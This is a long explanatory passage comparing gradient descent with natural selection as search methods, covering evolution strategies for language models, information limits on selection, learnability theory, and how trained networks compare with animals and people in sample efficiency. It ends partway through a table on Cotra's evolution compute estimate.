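Testing each parameter separately takes one forward pass per parameter, plus one at the start for comparison. (A forward pass means running the network once to get its output and its error.) Backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total equals roughly three forward passes. If a forward pass through a network with a billion parameters took one second, backpropagation would take about three seconds, and testing each parameter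 separately would take about 32 years.

Mutation is more like changing all the parameters at once, at random, and seeing whether the error falls. The resulting score combines the effects of a billion changes, so you can't tell from it which ones helped.

The loss can be calculated exactly. Let *g* be the gradient and *u* a random direction of length 1. A small step along *u* reveals only the slope in that direction, *g*·*u*. The squares of the slopes along *N* perpendicular directions add up to |*g*|², and a random direction gets an equal share on average:

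average of (*g*·*u*)² = |*g*|² / *N*.

A small step of gradient descent lowers the error in proportion to |*g*|². A step along a random direction *u*, scaled by the slope measured in that direction, lowers it in proportion to (*g*·*u*)². With *N* parameters, the random step therefore makes 1/*N* as much progress on average. That is half as much with two parameters and a billionth as much with a billion, because with that many parameters nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient (typically 89.998 degrees away).

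Averaging over many random directions improves the estimate, but slowly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that when the slope stays constant over the distance tested, the average squared error of the estimate is exactly (*N* + 1)/*K* times the squared length of the gradient, where *N* is the number of parameters and *K* is the number of directions. With a billion parameters, it takes a billion directions to bring the error down to the length of the gradient, and 100 billion to bring it down to a tenth of that.

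| Method | What changes in each test | Forward passes for a rough gradient | With 10^9 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Nothing | About 3 | 3 |
| One parameter at a time | One parameter | *N* + 1 | 10^9 |
| All parameters at once | Every parameter, at random | About *N* | 10^9 |
| All neurons at once | The activity of every neuron, at random | About the number of neurons | 10^6, with 1,000 inputs per neuron |

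The last row comes from a comparison by Marblestone and colleagues. A parameter affects the result only through the neuron it feeds, so disturbing the neurons instead of the parameters leaves far fewer unknowns. This method still takes hundreds of thousands of times as many passes as backpropagation, which computes the gradient for a given example without random error.

### Why the gap can be much smaller

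This arithmetic measures how accurately a method finds the gradient, but training only has to lower the error, and an inaccurate estimate can do that too. The average of *K* random directions points the right way on average, but it also includes a lot of random sideways movement. That movement does harm only in directions where the error curves upwards. If changing some combination of parameters makes no difference to what the network does, random movement in that direction does no harm.

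Suppose the error curves equally in *d* directions and is flat in all the others. The sideways movement then forces the programmer to take steps about *d*/*K* times smaller than gradient descent could, instead of *N*/*K* times smaller. With a billion parameters, 1,000 directions that matter and 30 random tests per step, training needs about 33 times as many steps as gradient descent, instead of 33 million times as many. At 30 forward passes per step, that is about 1,000 passes for each step of gradient descent, which takes the equivalent of three. Gradient descent is still more than 300 times as efficient, but its advantage no longer depends on the number of parameters.

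Hazelden and colleagues make the same point when they say that random sampling scales with the "effective dimensionality" of a problem. There is good evidence that this dimensionality can be low once a language model has been pre-trained. In 2021 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a language model with over 100 million parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They adjusted only 200 numbers, each of which controlled a random combination of parameters, and reached 90% of the performance they got by adjusting every parameter.

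But gradient descent had already trained that model. A network that starts from random parameters has far more to learn, as did the first nervous systems, and nobody has shown that so few directions would be enough for either.

### Selection as noisy gradient descent

Selection and gradient descent are more closely related than their difference in efficiency suggests. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied perhaps the simplest form of evolution. They took one network, added a small random number to every parameter, kept the change if the error did not rise, and repeated this many times. They proved that for very small mutations, the average path over many runs is the path of gradient descent, with a step size that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. Each run follows this path with random noise added.

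Very small mutations are equally likely to help or harm, so rejecting the harmful ones leaves mutations that point slightly downhill on average. This works even in a single lineage, without a population.

The proof was tested on two networks learning to reproduce a sine wave, one with 90 parameters and a deeper one with 7,489. For the smaller network, the average of 1,000 runs of mutation and selection closely matched gradient descent. With larger mutations, the results no longer matched, although the networks could still learn.

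The result concerns the direction in which the network's parameters move, not the computation needed to move them. In this test, which used a network with 90 parameters, ten mutations covered the same distance as one step of gradient descent, so averaging 1,000 runs meant testing 10,000 mutations per step. Single runs also learned, but their noise grows with the size of the network. The formulas that Whitelam and colleagues derive imply that the typical random movement in one mutation is √(π*N*) times the average movement downhill, where *N* is the number of parameters. This ratio is about 17 for 90 parameters and 56,000 for a billion.

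In 1979 Russell Lande showed a similar result for real populations. When selection acts on several traits at once, their averages move along the slope of fitness, but the amount of inherited variation in each trait and the way the traits vary together distort that movement. So a population can't follow the slope in directions where it has no inherited variation. Its variants have also survived earlier selection, so the directions they explore aren't uniformly random, which may make the search better than the 1/*N* formula implies.

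### From video games to language models

In 2017 two companies surprised researchers by training fairly large networks without backpropagation. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy, which makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. It matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on most of a set of Atari games, using 3 to 10 times as much play. Because it had no backward pass, it needed about a third of the computation for the same amount of play, so the total computation was similar. The work was also easy to split among many processors, because they had to exchange only their scores. With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated human body to walk in ten minutes.

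At Uber, Felipe Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which is closer to natural selection. It evolved networks with about four million parameters that played some Atari games as well as those trained by the leading methods. Trying random networks also worked surprisingly well on several games, which suggests these games were easier than people had thought. Another Uber team found that an evolution strategy with a large enough population could train a network with three million parameters to approach the performance of gradient descent at recognising handwritten digits.

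Most researchers still assumed that language models were far too large for this. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) then adjusted every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, testing only 30 altered copies at each step. By the formula above, a gradient estimated from 30 directions in a billion dimensions has an error nearly 6,000 times as long as the gradient. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the result as breaking a long-held assumption that populations had to be in the thousands.

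The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two common forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, and gave each method the same number of attempts at training questions.

| Model | Correct before tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
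| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

These differences are large, even though the reinforcement-learning methods were tuned separately for each model. But Countdown is a single narrow puzzle. Qiu and colleagues don't know why 30 copies are enough, but suggest it may be because only a small number of directions matter in a pre-trained model. They contrast their 30 with a population of 10,000 in OpenAI's 2017 work, though another recent paper gives OpenAI's largest population as 1,440.

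That paper, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* by Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), reduces the computation needed for each test. Altering a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs normally takes about 17 million random numbers for every copy. Their method, EGGROLL, instead multiplies two lists of 4,096 random numbers, so all the copies can share most of the arithmetic. With large populations, it trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% using GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved the method by testing each random direction once instead of twice. In the same training time, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 14 percentage points higher on school mathematics problems with their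 version than with EGGROLL.

All these comparisons with language models concern the last stage of training, after gradient descent has done most of the training. Sarkar and colleagues also pre-trained a small network from scratch to predict text one character at a time, using populations from two to 1,048,576. Small populations did much worse than large ones. The largest reached a slightly lower error than a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

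This factor of 180 is the most direct measurement of the gap, but the two networks differed in more than their training method. The evolved network had a different design and used whole-number arithmetic, which runs faster on a GPU. The other network was trained with plain gradient descent, not the improved versions that companies use. Backpropagation also probably left much of its GPU idle because each step processed so little data. The gap in the number of arithmetic operations is therefore likely to be larger than 180. Nobody has measured how it changes for networks thousands of times the size.

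### How much selection can write into a genome

We can also compare the two searches by how much information each can store per generation or per example. David MacKay, a physicist, worked this out for a simple population in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Each animal in his model has a genome of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of bits set correctly. Every generation produces twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half live.

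Without sex, such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. New variation comes only from mutation, and once most of the bits are right, most mutations are harmful. A high mutation rate therefore does more damage than selection can repair.

With sex, the limit is about √*G* bits per generation. Two parents usually have different bits wrong, and their offspring get a random mixture, so the number of correct bits an offspring inherits typically differs from its parents' average by around √*G*. Keeping the better half of the offspring then raises the population's average by a similar amount. Sex creates this variation without lowering average fitness, which mutation can't do.

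Raj's learner, described earlier, needed 400 million correct bits. At one bit per generation, evolution would take 400 million generations to acquire them, roughly as many as human ancestors may have had since the first neurons. At √*G*, the limit for sexual species, it would acquire 20,000 bits per generation and take only tens of thousands of generations. That limit is therefore much too high to explain why evolution took so long. MacKay's model leaves out most of what slows real populations. It assumes that every bit helps independently of the others, that parents' genes mix freely and that half of all offspring die because they lack the right bits. In nature, most deaths have little to do with any one set of genes.

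*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik, 2022) gives a more general limit. Information here means how far selection has pushed a population's gene frequencies from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Each generation, it can grow by at most the population size multiplied by the cost of selection. One measure of this cost is how much relative fitness varies between individuals. The limit holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and mating.

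If human ancestors had a breeding population of 10,000 and a variance in relative fitness of 0.01, selection could add at most on the order of 100 bits of information per generation. Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that limit comes to about 24 million bits, or three megabytes, for everything selection changed, including skin, gut and immune system. The inputs are guesses, but the result supports the view that the last steps to the human brain were fairly small.

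Hledík, Barton and Tkačik also found that the amount of selection needed to maintain information in a genome depends on how the information is stored. Maintaining one particular gene variant against mutation and chance takes much more selection than maintaining the same amount of information spread thinly over many genes, as happens with height.

Gradient descent on text has far more information to work with. A token that the network gave a probability of one eighth provides three bits. At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens provided almost a trillion bits in a single training run. Much of this was repetitive or useless, so the figure is also an upper limit.

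### Valiant's model of evolution as learning

We can't tell from either limit on information which abilities selection can find at all. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed studying this by treating evolution as a restricted kind of machine learning.

In Valiant's model of evolution, an organism might have to decide whether to make an enzyme based on which of 100 chemicals are present. Its fitness is how often its rule for deciding agrees with the ideal rule. Each generation tries a limited number of mutated rules and keeps one that does better, or a neutral one if none does. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal rule in the class with a realistic number of generations, mutants and experiences. By realistic he means that these numbers grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

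Selection is restricted to using a genome's total score, whereas an ordinary learner can use the right answer for each situation. Valiant showed that some simple rules are still evolvable, such as making the enzyme only when a certain few chemicals are all present, provided that all combinations of chemicals are equally common. Adding a correct chemical to the rule raises the score, so selection can build the rule gradually.

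Other rules have no such path. Suppose the organism should make the enzyme when an odd number of chemicals from a secret list are present. A rule with the wrong list is right exactly half the time, even if the list is wrong by only one chemical, so selection can't favor a nearly correct list over any other wrong one. With 100 chemicals, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. Someone who could see the individual cases could work out the list from a little over 100 of them with ordinary algebra. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvable rules are exactly those that a learner can find using only how strongly its guesses correlate with the right answer.

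Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that gradient descent also fails on odd-or-even rules, because the gradient is almost the same whichever list is correct. Computing slopes quickly doesn't help when neither method has a slope to follow. So in this model, the advantage of gradient descent is mostly speed, not an ability to find things that selection never could.

The model is too abstract to be used to estimate how long evolution should take. In theory, evolution counts as realistic even if the number of generations grows as the tenth power of the problem's size, but that many generations could easily take longer than the age of the Earth. The original version also leaves out sexual reproduction. Varun Kanade showed in 2011 that adding it can greatly reduce the number of generations needed to evolve some kinds of rule, which fits MacKay's result.

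### What a programmer could do better

A programmer who used selection instead of gradients would not have to copy nature's version. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A programmer could notice this and allow riskier changes for a while, or set intelligence tests that gradually get harder, so that the next step is always within reach. When selection for intelligence is weak, each useful change also spreads slowly, which delays later changes that depend on it, and these delays add up.

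Evolution also loses many useful mutations by chance. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage survives with a probability of about twice that advantage. A mutation that gives a worm 1% more offspring disappears about 98% of the time, so the species has to produce it about 50 times, on average, before it spreads. A programmer could measure the advantage more carefully and keep the mutation the first time.

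Cotra's worm population also looks larger than a search needs. If her 10^21 worms belong to a million species, each species has 10^15 members. A given letter of a worm's DNA changes about twice in a billion births, so each single-letter change occurs about two million times per generation in every species. This repetition is not entirely wasteful, because a large population also produces combinations of changes. Two particular changes would appear together in the same newborn once every few hundred generations, which could matter if neither helps without the other.

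Haldane's factor is less than two orders of magnitude, and the repetition of single changes may account for six. Nobody knows how large the other savings are in total or how much the savings overlap, so nobody can yet narrow Shulman and Bostrom's range of 5 to 25 orders of magnitude. Their range is for better evolutionary algorithms, so gradients might save more. But multiplying their figure by the number of parameters would count some savings twice, since gradients are efficient partly because they remove the noise that large populations average out.

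### Where gradient descent loses its advantage

Gradient descent needs a differentiable objective, meaning one that changes smoothly as the parameters change, through steps whose slopes are known. A worm's offspring count isn't differentiable, because it depends on discrete letters of DNA, the growth of a body, encounters with predators and a mate's choice. If someone could calculate how the count depends on each letter of the genome, gradient descent might be more efficient than selection by a factor as large as the number of letters, which is 100 million for *C. elegans* and three billion for a person. Nobody can, so getting this gain requires replacing evolution's problem with one that has gradients, such as predicting text, rather than rerunning evolution as it happened.

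Brains may already have some of gradient descent's advantage over selection. Marblestone and colleagues review several ways in which neurons could approximate backpropagation. In one simple method, errors travel backwards through fixed random connections instead of an exact copy of the forward ones, and the forward connections gradually adapt until these signals become useful. This works nearly as well as backpropagation on a variety of tasks. Nobody knows whether brains do it. If they do, learning within a lifetime is already fairly efficient, and gradient descent improves mainly on the slow process of selection across generations.

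Reinforcement learning combines gradient descent with random search. The network's calculations are differentiable, but the world that responds to its actions usually isn't. The agent therefore has to try different actions at random and see which ones earn a reward, and backpropagation then makes those actions more likely. The random search covers a sequence of actions instead of billions of parameters, which is still a large saving. But a single score at the end doesn't show which actions along the way earned it. In a theoretical analysis that Qiu and colleagues cite, the amount of experience needed grows with the fourth power of the task's length, so a task ten times as long could need 10,000 times as much experience.

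The score also contains little information. Passing or failing gives at most one bit, and if an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt gives only about a hundredth of a bit on average. A 10,000-token attempt at a hard problem can therefore provide less information than a single surprising word in pre-training. This helps explain why evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning on Countdown but need so many more GPU-hours than backpropagation for pre-training. On Countdown, both methods learn from one score per answer, whereas in pre-training, backpropagation uses an error for every token.

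Gradient descent also can't set the number of layers, because a network can't have a fraction of a layer. People usually choose the layout by trial. Researchers have sometimes made the choice differentiable by including all the options, each with an adjustable weight. In 2018 one such method, DARTS, designed an image classifier in about four GPU-days. An evolutionary search had taken 3,150 GPU-days to find a slightly better one. But in both cases people had chosen the small set of parts to combine.

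Gradient descent also improves only the measure of error or reward that the developer sets, even if that measure leaves out something important. The developer could aim at learning ability itself by calculating a gradient through a whole period of learning. This works for short periods, as in the meta-learning method mentioned earlier. It works least well over long periods, like the generation evolution took to test such a goal, because the computer has to store or recalculate every intermediate step and small errors can grow until the gradient is useless.

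## Which evolved abilities trained networks have matched

How easily developers can get examples of an ability, or let a computer check each attempt, predicts networks' success better than the ability's age does. If an ability could come only from a search as long as evolution's, networks should do worst at the oldest abilities. But trained networks are good at seeing and walking, which are both hundreds of millions of years old. Robots are still bad at handling objects, a much younger skill that primates refined within the past 66 million years or so.

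### Seeing

The usual test of object recognition allows five guesses at which of 1,000 categories an ImageNet photograph belongs to. Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of those wrong. In 2015 Microsoft's ResNet network got 3.6% wrong after training on 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. The test suited a machine because over 100 of the categories are dog breeds, which people find hard to tell apart.

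For several years, people remained much better than networks at recognising objects in blurred, noisy or hand-drawn pictures. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with 90 people on 17 sets of such pictures, and the best networks did at least as well as people on most of them. One was OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. But networks and people made mistakes on different pictures, so they were probably relying on different cues.

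In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues tested how closely a network's inner workings resemble those of the visual cortex. They trained a network only to recognise objects, then used weighted sums of its units' activity to predict how neurons late in a monkey's visual pathway respond to pictures. The predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf ran similar tests on more than 600 networks. With larger networks and more data, the networks' choices kept becoming more like those of primates, but their predictions of neural activity stopped improving. Training on object recognition therefore seems to make a network's method more like the brain's up to a point, after which the network develops a different method that works about as well.

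### Walking and handling objects

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots on a single consumer graphics card. In simulation, they varied the physics, roughened the ground and pushed the robots so that the controllers wouldn't depend on the simulation's exact details. The controllers also worked on the real robots. The card performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, so 15 minutes of training took at most 7×10^16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in about 70 seconds.

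People supplied much of what the networks needed to learn to walk, including a body with suitable joints, a simulator and a reward for walking. But the networks learned to use that body without millions of years of selection. Walking is also well suited to simulation because the feet touch the ground in only a few places, the physics is simple and a computer can easily tell when a robot has fallen over.

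Handling objects is harder to simulate because fingers slip, cloth folds and jar lids stick. Developers therefore rely more on recordings of real movement, which are expensive. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from over 100,000 hours of these recordings, about as long as a person has been awake by the age of 17. The model succeeded at 57.4% of the simulated household tasks in a test called RoboCasa365, 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best model.

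Tasks that a robot has not practised are much harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports success rates for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. On practised tasks, the rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 53% for screwing in a light bulb and zero for putting a ring on a peg. On unpractised tasks, it averaged 24%. The robot could sometimes close a microwave but not a laptop. The task names match those of RLBench, a standard set of simulated tasks. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in real homes that were new to it. It could tidy parts of kitchens and bedrooms, but sometimes could not manage unfamiliar drawer handles.

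Robots are limited less by their bodies than by how they are controlled. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm by remote control within hours. The person can then make the arm do things that no trained network can. This is good evidence that people have a capacity for controlling movement that robots lack, though the operators also have decades of experience with their own hands.

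### Language, mathematics and programming

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. In programming, *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic measured this itself, and the share of code a model writes doesn't show how much of the thinking it did. Both companies trained their models first on human text and then on tasks with checkable answers.

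As Sutskever noted, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Writing is about 200 generations old and programming about three. At the rough limit of 100 bits per generation worked out earlier, selection could have added at most 20,000 bits to the genome since writing began, about a page of text. So a network that proves theorems has matched an ability people learned rather than one evolution built directly.

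Language is recent by evolutionary standards. People have spoken for at least 100,000 years, or thousands of generations, and probably much longer. Language models have matched most of this ability in writing without first learning to move around in the world. Brooks thought reasoning would be simple only once a system could do that. He may still be right about systems that learn alone, since language models are trained on text written by people with bodies.

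### Unfamiliar games

It is harder to tell whether a model can learn something new or has merely practised something similar. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, addresses this with small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and the rules. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

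The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) then reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and manages its record of earlier ones. The model got the lower score with a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher score with features that OpenAI had designed for managing what stays in the model's prompt.

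The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether a built system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because people also use their own memory when they play. Whether training has produced a general learner is better judged by the 62.7%, since engineers designed the memory that accounts for the difference between the two scores. The scores suggest that Astra can usually work out a game's rules but often fails to keep track of what it has found. Neither score shows whether a system can keep learning for months, or how much it practiced on similar games during training.

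Tests from animal psychology measure more basic abilities, such as finding food behind an obstacle. In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues built a simulated arena with hundreds of these tests and held a competition for AI agents. The winner passed fewer than half of the tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave 40 of them to children aged six to ten. The best agents did about as well as the children at simple navigation but much worse when they had to take a detour or remember where food had disappeared.

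In 2024 another group tested language models in the same arena. Without any training for it, the models did about as well as the competition agents but worse than the children. These models are much older than the ones that improved so quickly on ARC-AGI-3, so the result probably underestimates what current models can do.

### How much experience networks need

A network can match an ability and still need far more experience than an animal to acquire it. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is near the top of the range his figures imply; the low end is about 50,000-fold.

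*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, collects figures for other skills and argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. The table uses figures from the post and from Patel, and assumes an average driving speed of 25 miles an hour.

| Skill | A person | A trained system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words by adulthood | 15 to 40 trillion tokens, for leading open models | 75,000 to 200,000 |
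| *StarCraft II*, a strategy game | Less than a year of play | AlphaStar: 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years against itself | Over 13,000 |
| Driving | 20 hours | Waymo: 200 million miles, or 8 million hours | 400,000 |
| Driving, counting life so far | 16 years | The same | About 90 |
| 26 Atari games | About 2 hours per game | EfficientZero V2: 2 hours per game | About 1 |

The two rows for driving show how much the comparison depends on what counts as experience. A learner driver already knows how objects move, what pedestrians want and what a red light means. But even if every hour a 16-year-old has been awake counts as experience, Waymo's cars have far more hours of driving. Distance driven is only a rough guide to training data, because companies don't train on every mile and add billions of simulated ones.

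EfficientZero V2 is the best evidence that networks can learn quickly from scratch. It learns a model of each Atari game and uses it to try out moves before making them. After two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. Its average score was 2.43 times the human one, but very high scores on a few games account for much of that. In *Private Eye*, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 points, while a person scores about 70,000.

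Byrnes questions whether imagined practice should count as efficient. In the comments on the *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* post, he points to AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, he would still want to know about the 40 million. A person imagining a chess game isn't taking in much else, so the game uses up part of a lifetime, a limit that computers don't have. EfficientZero V2 therefore shows that developers can replace experience with computation, but not that the system learns as people do.

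### What a child's share of words can teach

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from as much language as a child gets. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13, or on 10 million in a harder version. A standard test then presents pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and checks whether the network assigns that one a higher probability.

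The winner of the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, which limited training text to 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, judged grammar about as well as Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. So a network doesn't need trillions of tokens, or millions of years of selection for grammar, to judge most English sentences correctly. But the small models acquired far less knowledge than Llama 2, and a 13-year-old can do much more with language than spot bad grammar. The best entrants also went through their text many times, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally did better.

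Some entrants tried presenting easy text first, as parents do with small children, but it helped little. Others combined text with pictures, but in 2024 none beat the organisers' baseline models. Better results have come from recordings of a child's surroundings. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between six months and two years of age, together with the words spoken nearby. Given a word such as "ball", the network chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. It started with random parameters, and its training data covered only about 1% of the child's waking life. Most two-year-olds would do better, but they have also seen much more.

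### Whether to count evolution's experience

People who defend neural networks often say that evolution is the human equivalent of pre-training, so it is unfair to start the comparison with humans at birth. Patel replies, as he did to Karpathy, that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's parameters, so the training itself has to happen within a lifetime.

At three bits per token, 15 trillion tokens of training text contain at most about 5×10^13 bits, some 7,500 times as many as the human genome. A baby therefore can't inherit anything close to the amount of information a network gets from its text. But a small amount of inherited information can replace a great deal of experience if it describes something that applies everywhere, such as the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

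An experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. They disguised the recognisable parts of a simple platform game, turning ladders, monsters and keys into plain blocks or odd textures. People finished the original in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the main visual cues were hidden together, and many resorted to memorising which moves worked. Most of these changes hardly affected a network that learned a related game from scratch, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects. People learn some of this knowledge in childhood rather than inheriting it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from evolution.

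As the post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid programs, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The patterns contained no language, yet the model then learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a model prepared with ten times as much web text. This is direct evidence that abstract practice can replace some real data, but a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the gap in learning efficiency between networks and people.

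Cotra says babies may be born prepared for faces, the edges of objects, basic physics and the structure of language. She suggests that a network might need a fixed amount of extra learning to catch up. If that were the only difference, a pre-trained network should then learn new skills about as easily as an educated adult.

Patel says trained networks have not matched people's ability to learn new skills from little instruction and practice. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, even one as narrow as tidying up a Word document, and during reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. A person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Patel had earlier made much the same objection to Amodei, and before that in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

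This argument is stronger than the one about trillions of tokens, because evolution's head start can't explain the gap. But the gap partly reflects what companies are willing to spend, and a hundred experts may be improving a model from good to excellent at a skill that millions of customers will use. Models can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in the prompt, as the LessWrong post points out, though such quick learning lasts only for the conversation, and learning that changes their parameters is slow. Replying to Patel, oneill c agrees that the gap is real but says it measures the wrong learning loop, which is close to Buckman's view that pre-training plays the role of evolution.

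Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. If so, a childhood shouldn't be treated as one long training run, because counting the hours before a skill appears overestimates how much experience it took.

### Senses and brain size

A count of words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. The LessWrong post estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4×10^15 bits, roughly 15 times the information in the largest open text collections. Patel's figure for all the senses up to adulthood is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times lower. The estimates differ so much because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and nobody knows how to count only the useful part.

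Better evidence comes from people born blind, who are as intelligent as anyone else even though Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the data that reaches the brain is visual. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people learn so efficiently. What they do with it may matter more. A child who wonders whether a cup will float can drop it in the bath, while a network in pre-training doesn't select its own training data.

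The brain's size could be another explanation, because larger networks learn more from each example. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, which the LessWrong post compares with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of Anthropic's largest models. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates the brain's storage capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, the rumoured model would take up about 10 terabytes.

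Patel uses a formula to argue that size isn't enough. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models and found that their error on text, known as the loss, approximately follows

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Making the network infinitely large removes the middle term. The last term can then grow to take its place, which means training on less data for the same loss.

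If the developer divided the computation optimally between size and data, the middle term equals *β*/*α* times the last one. An infinitely large network could therefore manage with (1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*) times less data. That is about 9 times less with the original constants, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, and about 7 times less with the constants as corrected in 2024. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people, who need thousands to millions of times less data, must learn differently.

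The limit doesn't apply to every model. Companies often train small networks on far more data than the best division would give them, because small networks are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1's smallest version has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The corrected formula implies that an infinitely large network could reach the same loss with about 170 times less data, or 90 billion tokens. That is 450 times what a person takes in, so Patel's conclusion still holds.

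A weakness of his argument is that it relies on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models have done this better than people since at least 2022, and no person reaches the loss in the formula after 200 million words or any other number. The formula compares networks with larger networks, and a network might understand as well as a person at a much higher loss.

Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing program would learn to drive this way, and that if one could, companies would already be using it because it would be far easier than what they do now. The post's author concedes that some ideas are missing, but he gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as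 a person with about two years of varied driving experience. Such a network would be too big to run on a car's computer.

Many of the improvements predicted in the post, such as imagined practice and larger networks, use more computation so that a network can learn from less experience. A network that learns from as little data as a child might therefore take more computation to train than today's models. Patel also points out that companies can afford wasteful training because they can train a model once and use what it learned in billions of conversations. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger obstacle for robots and for jobs that keep changing, where new data are expensive or arrive too late.

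### Cotra's comparison with animals

Cotra thinks evolution's computation would very likely be enough to train transformative AI, partly because networks have already matched some animal abilities with far less. The table compares her estimate of evolution's total, 10^41 FLOP, with the computation used in three training runs. The figure for CLIP is approximate, and Grok 4 represents current language models because companies publish little about the others.

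| Ability | Training run (FLOP) | Cotra's total is larger by a factor of | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs (Seo and colleagues) | Under 10^17 | Over 10^24 | Robot body, simulator, reward |
| Recognising objects (CLIP) | About 10^22 | 10^19 | Network layout, 400 million captioned pictures |
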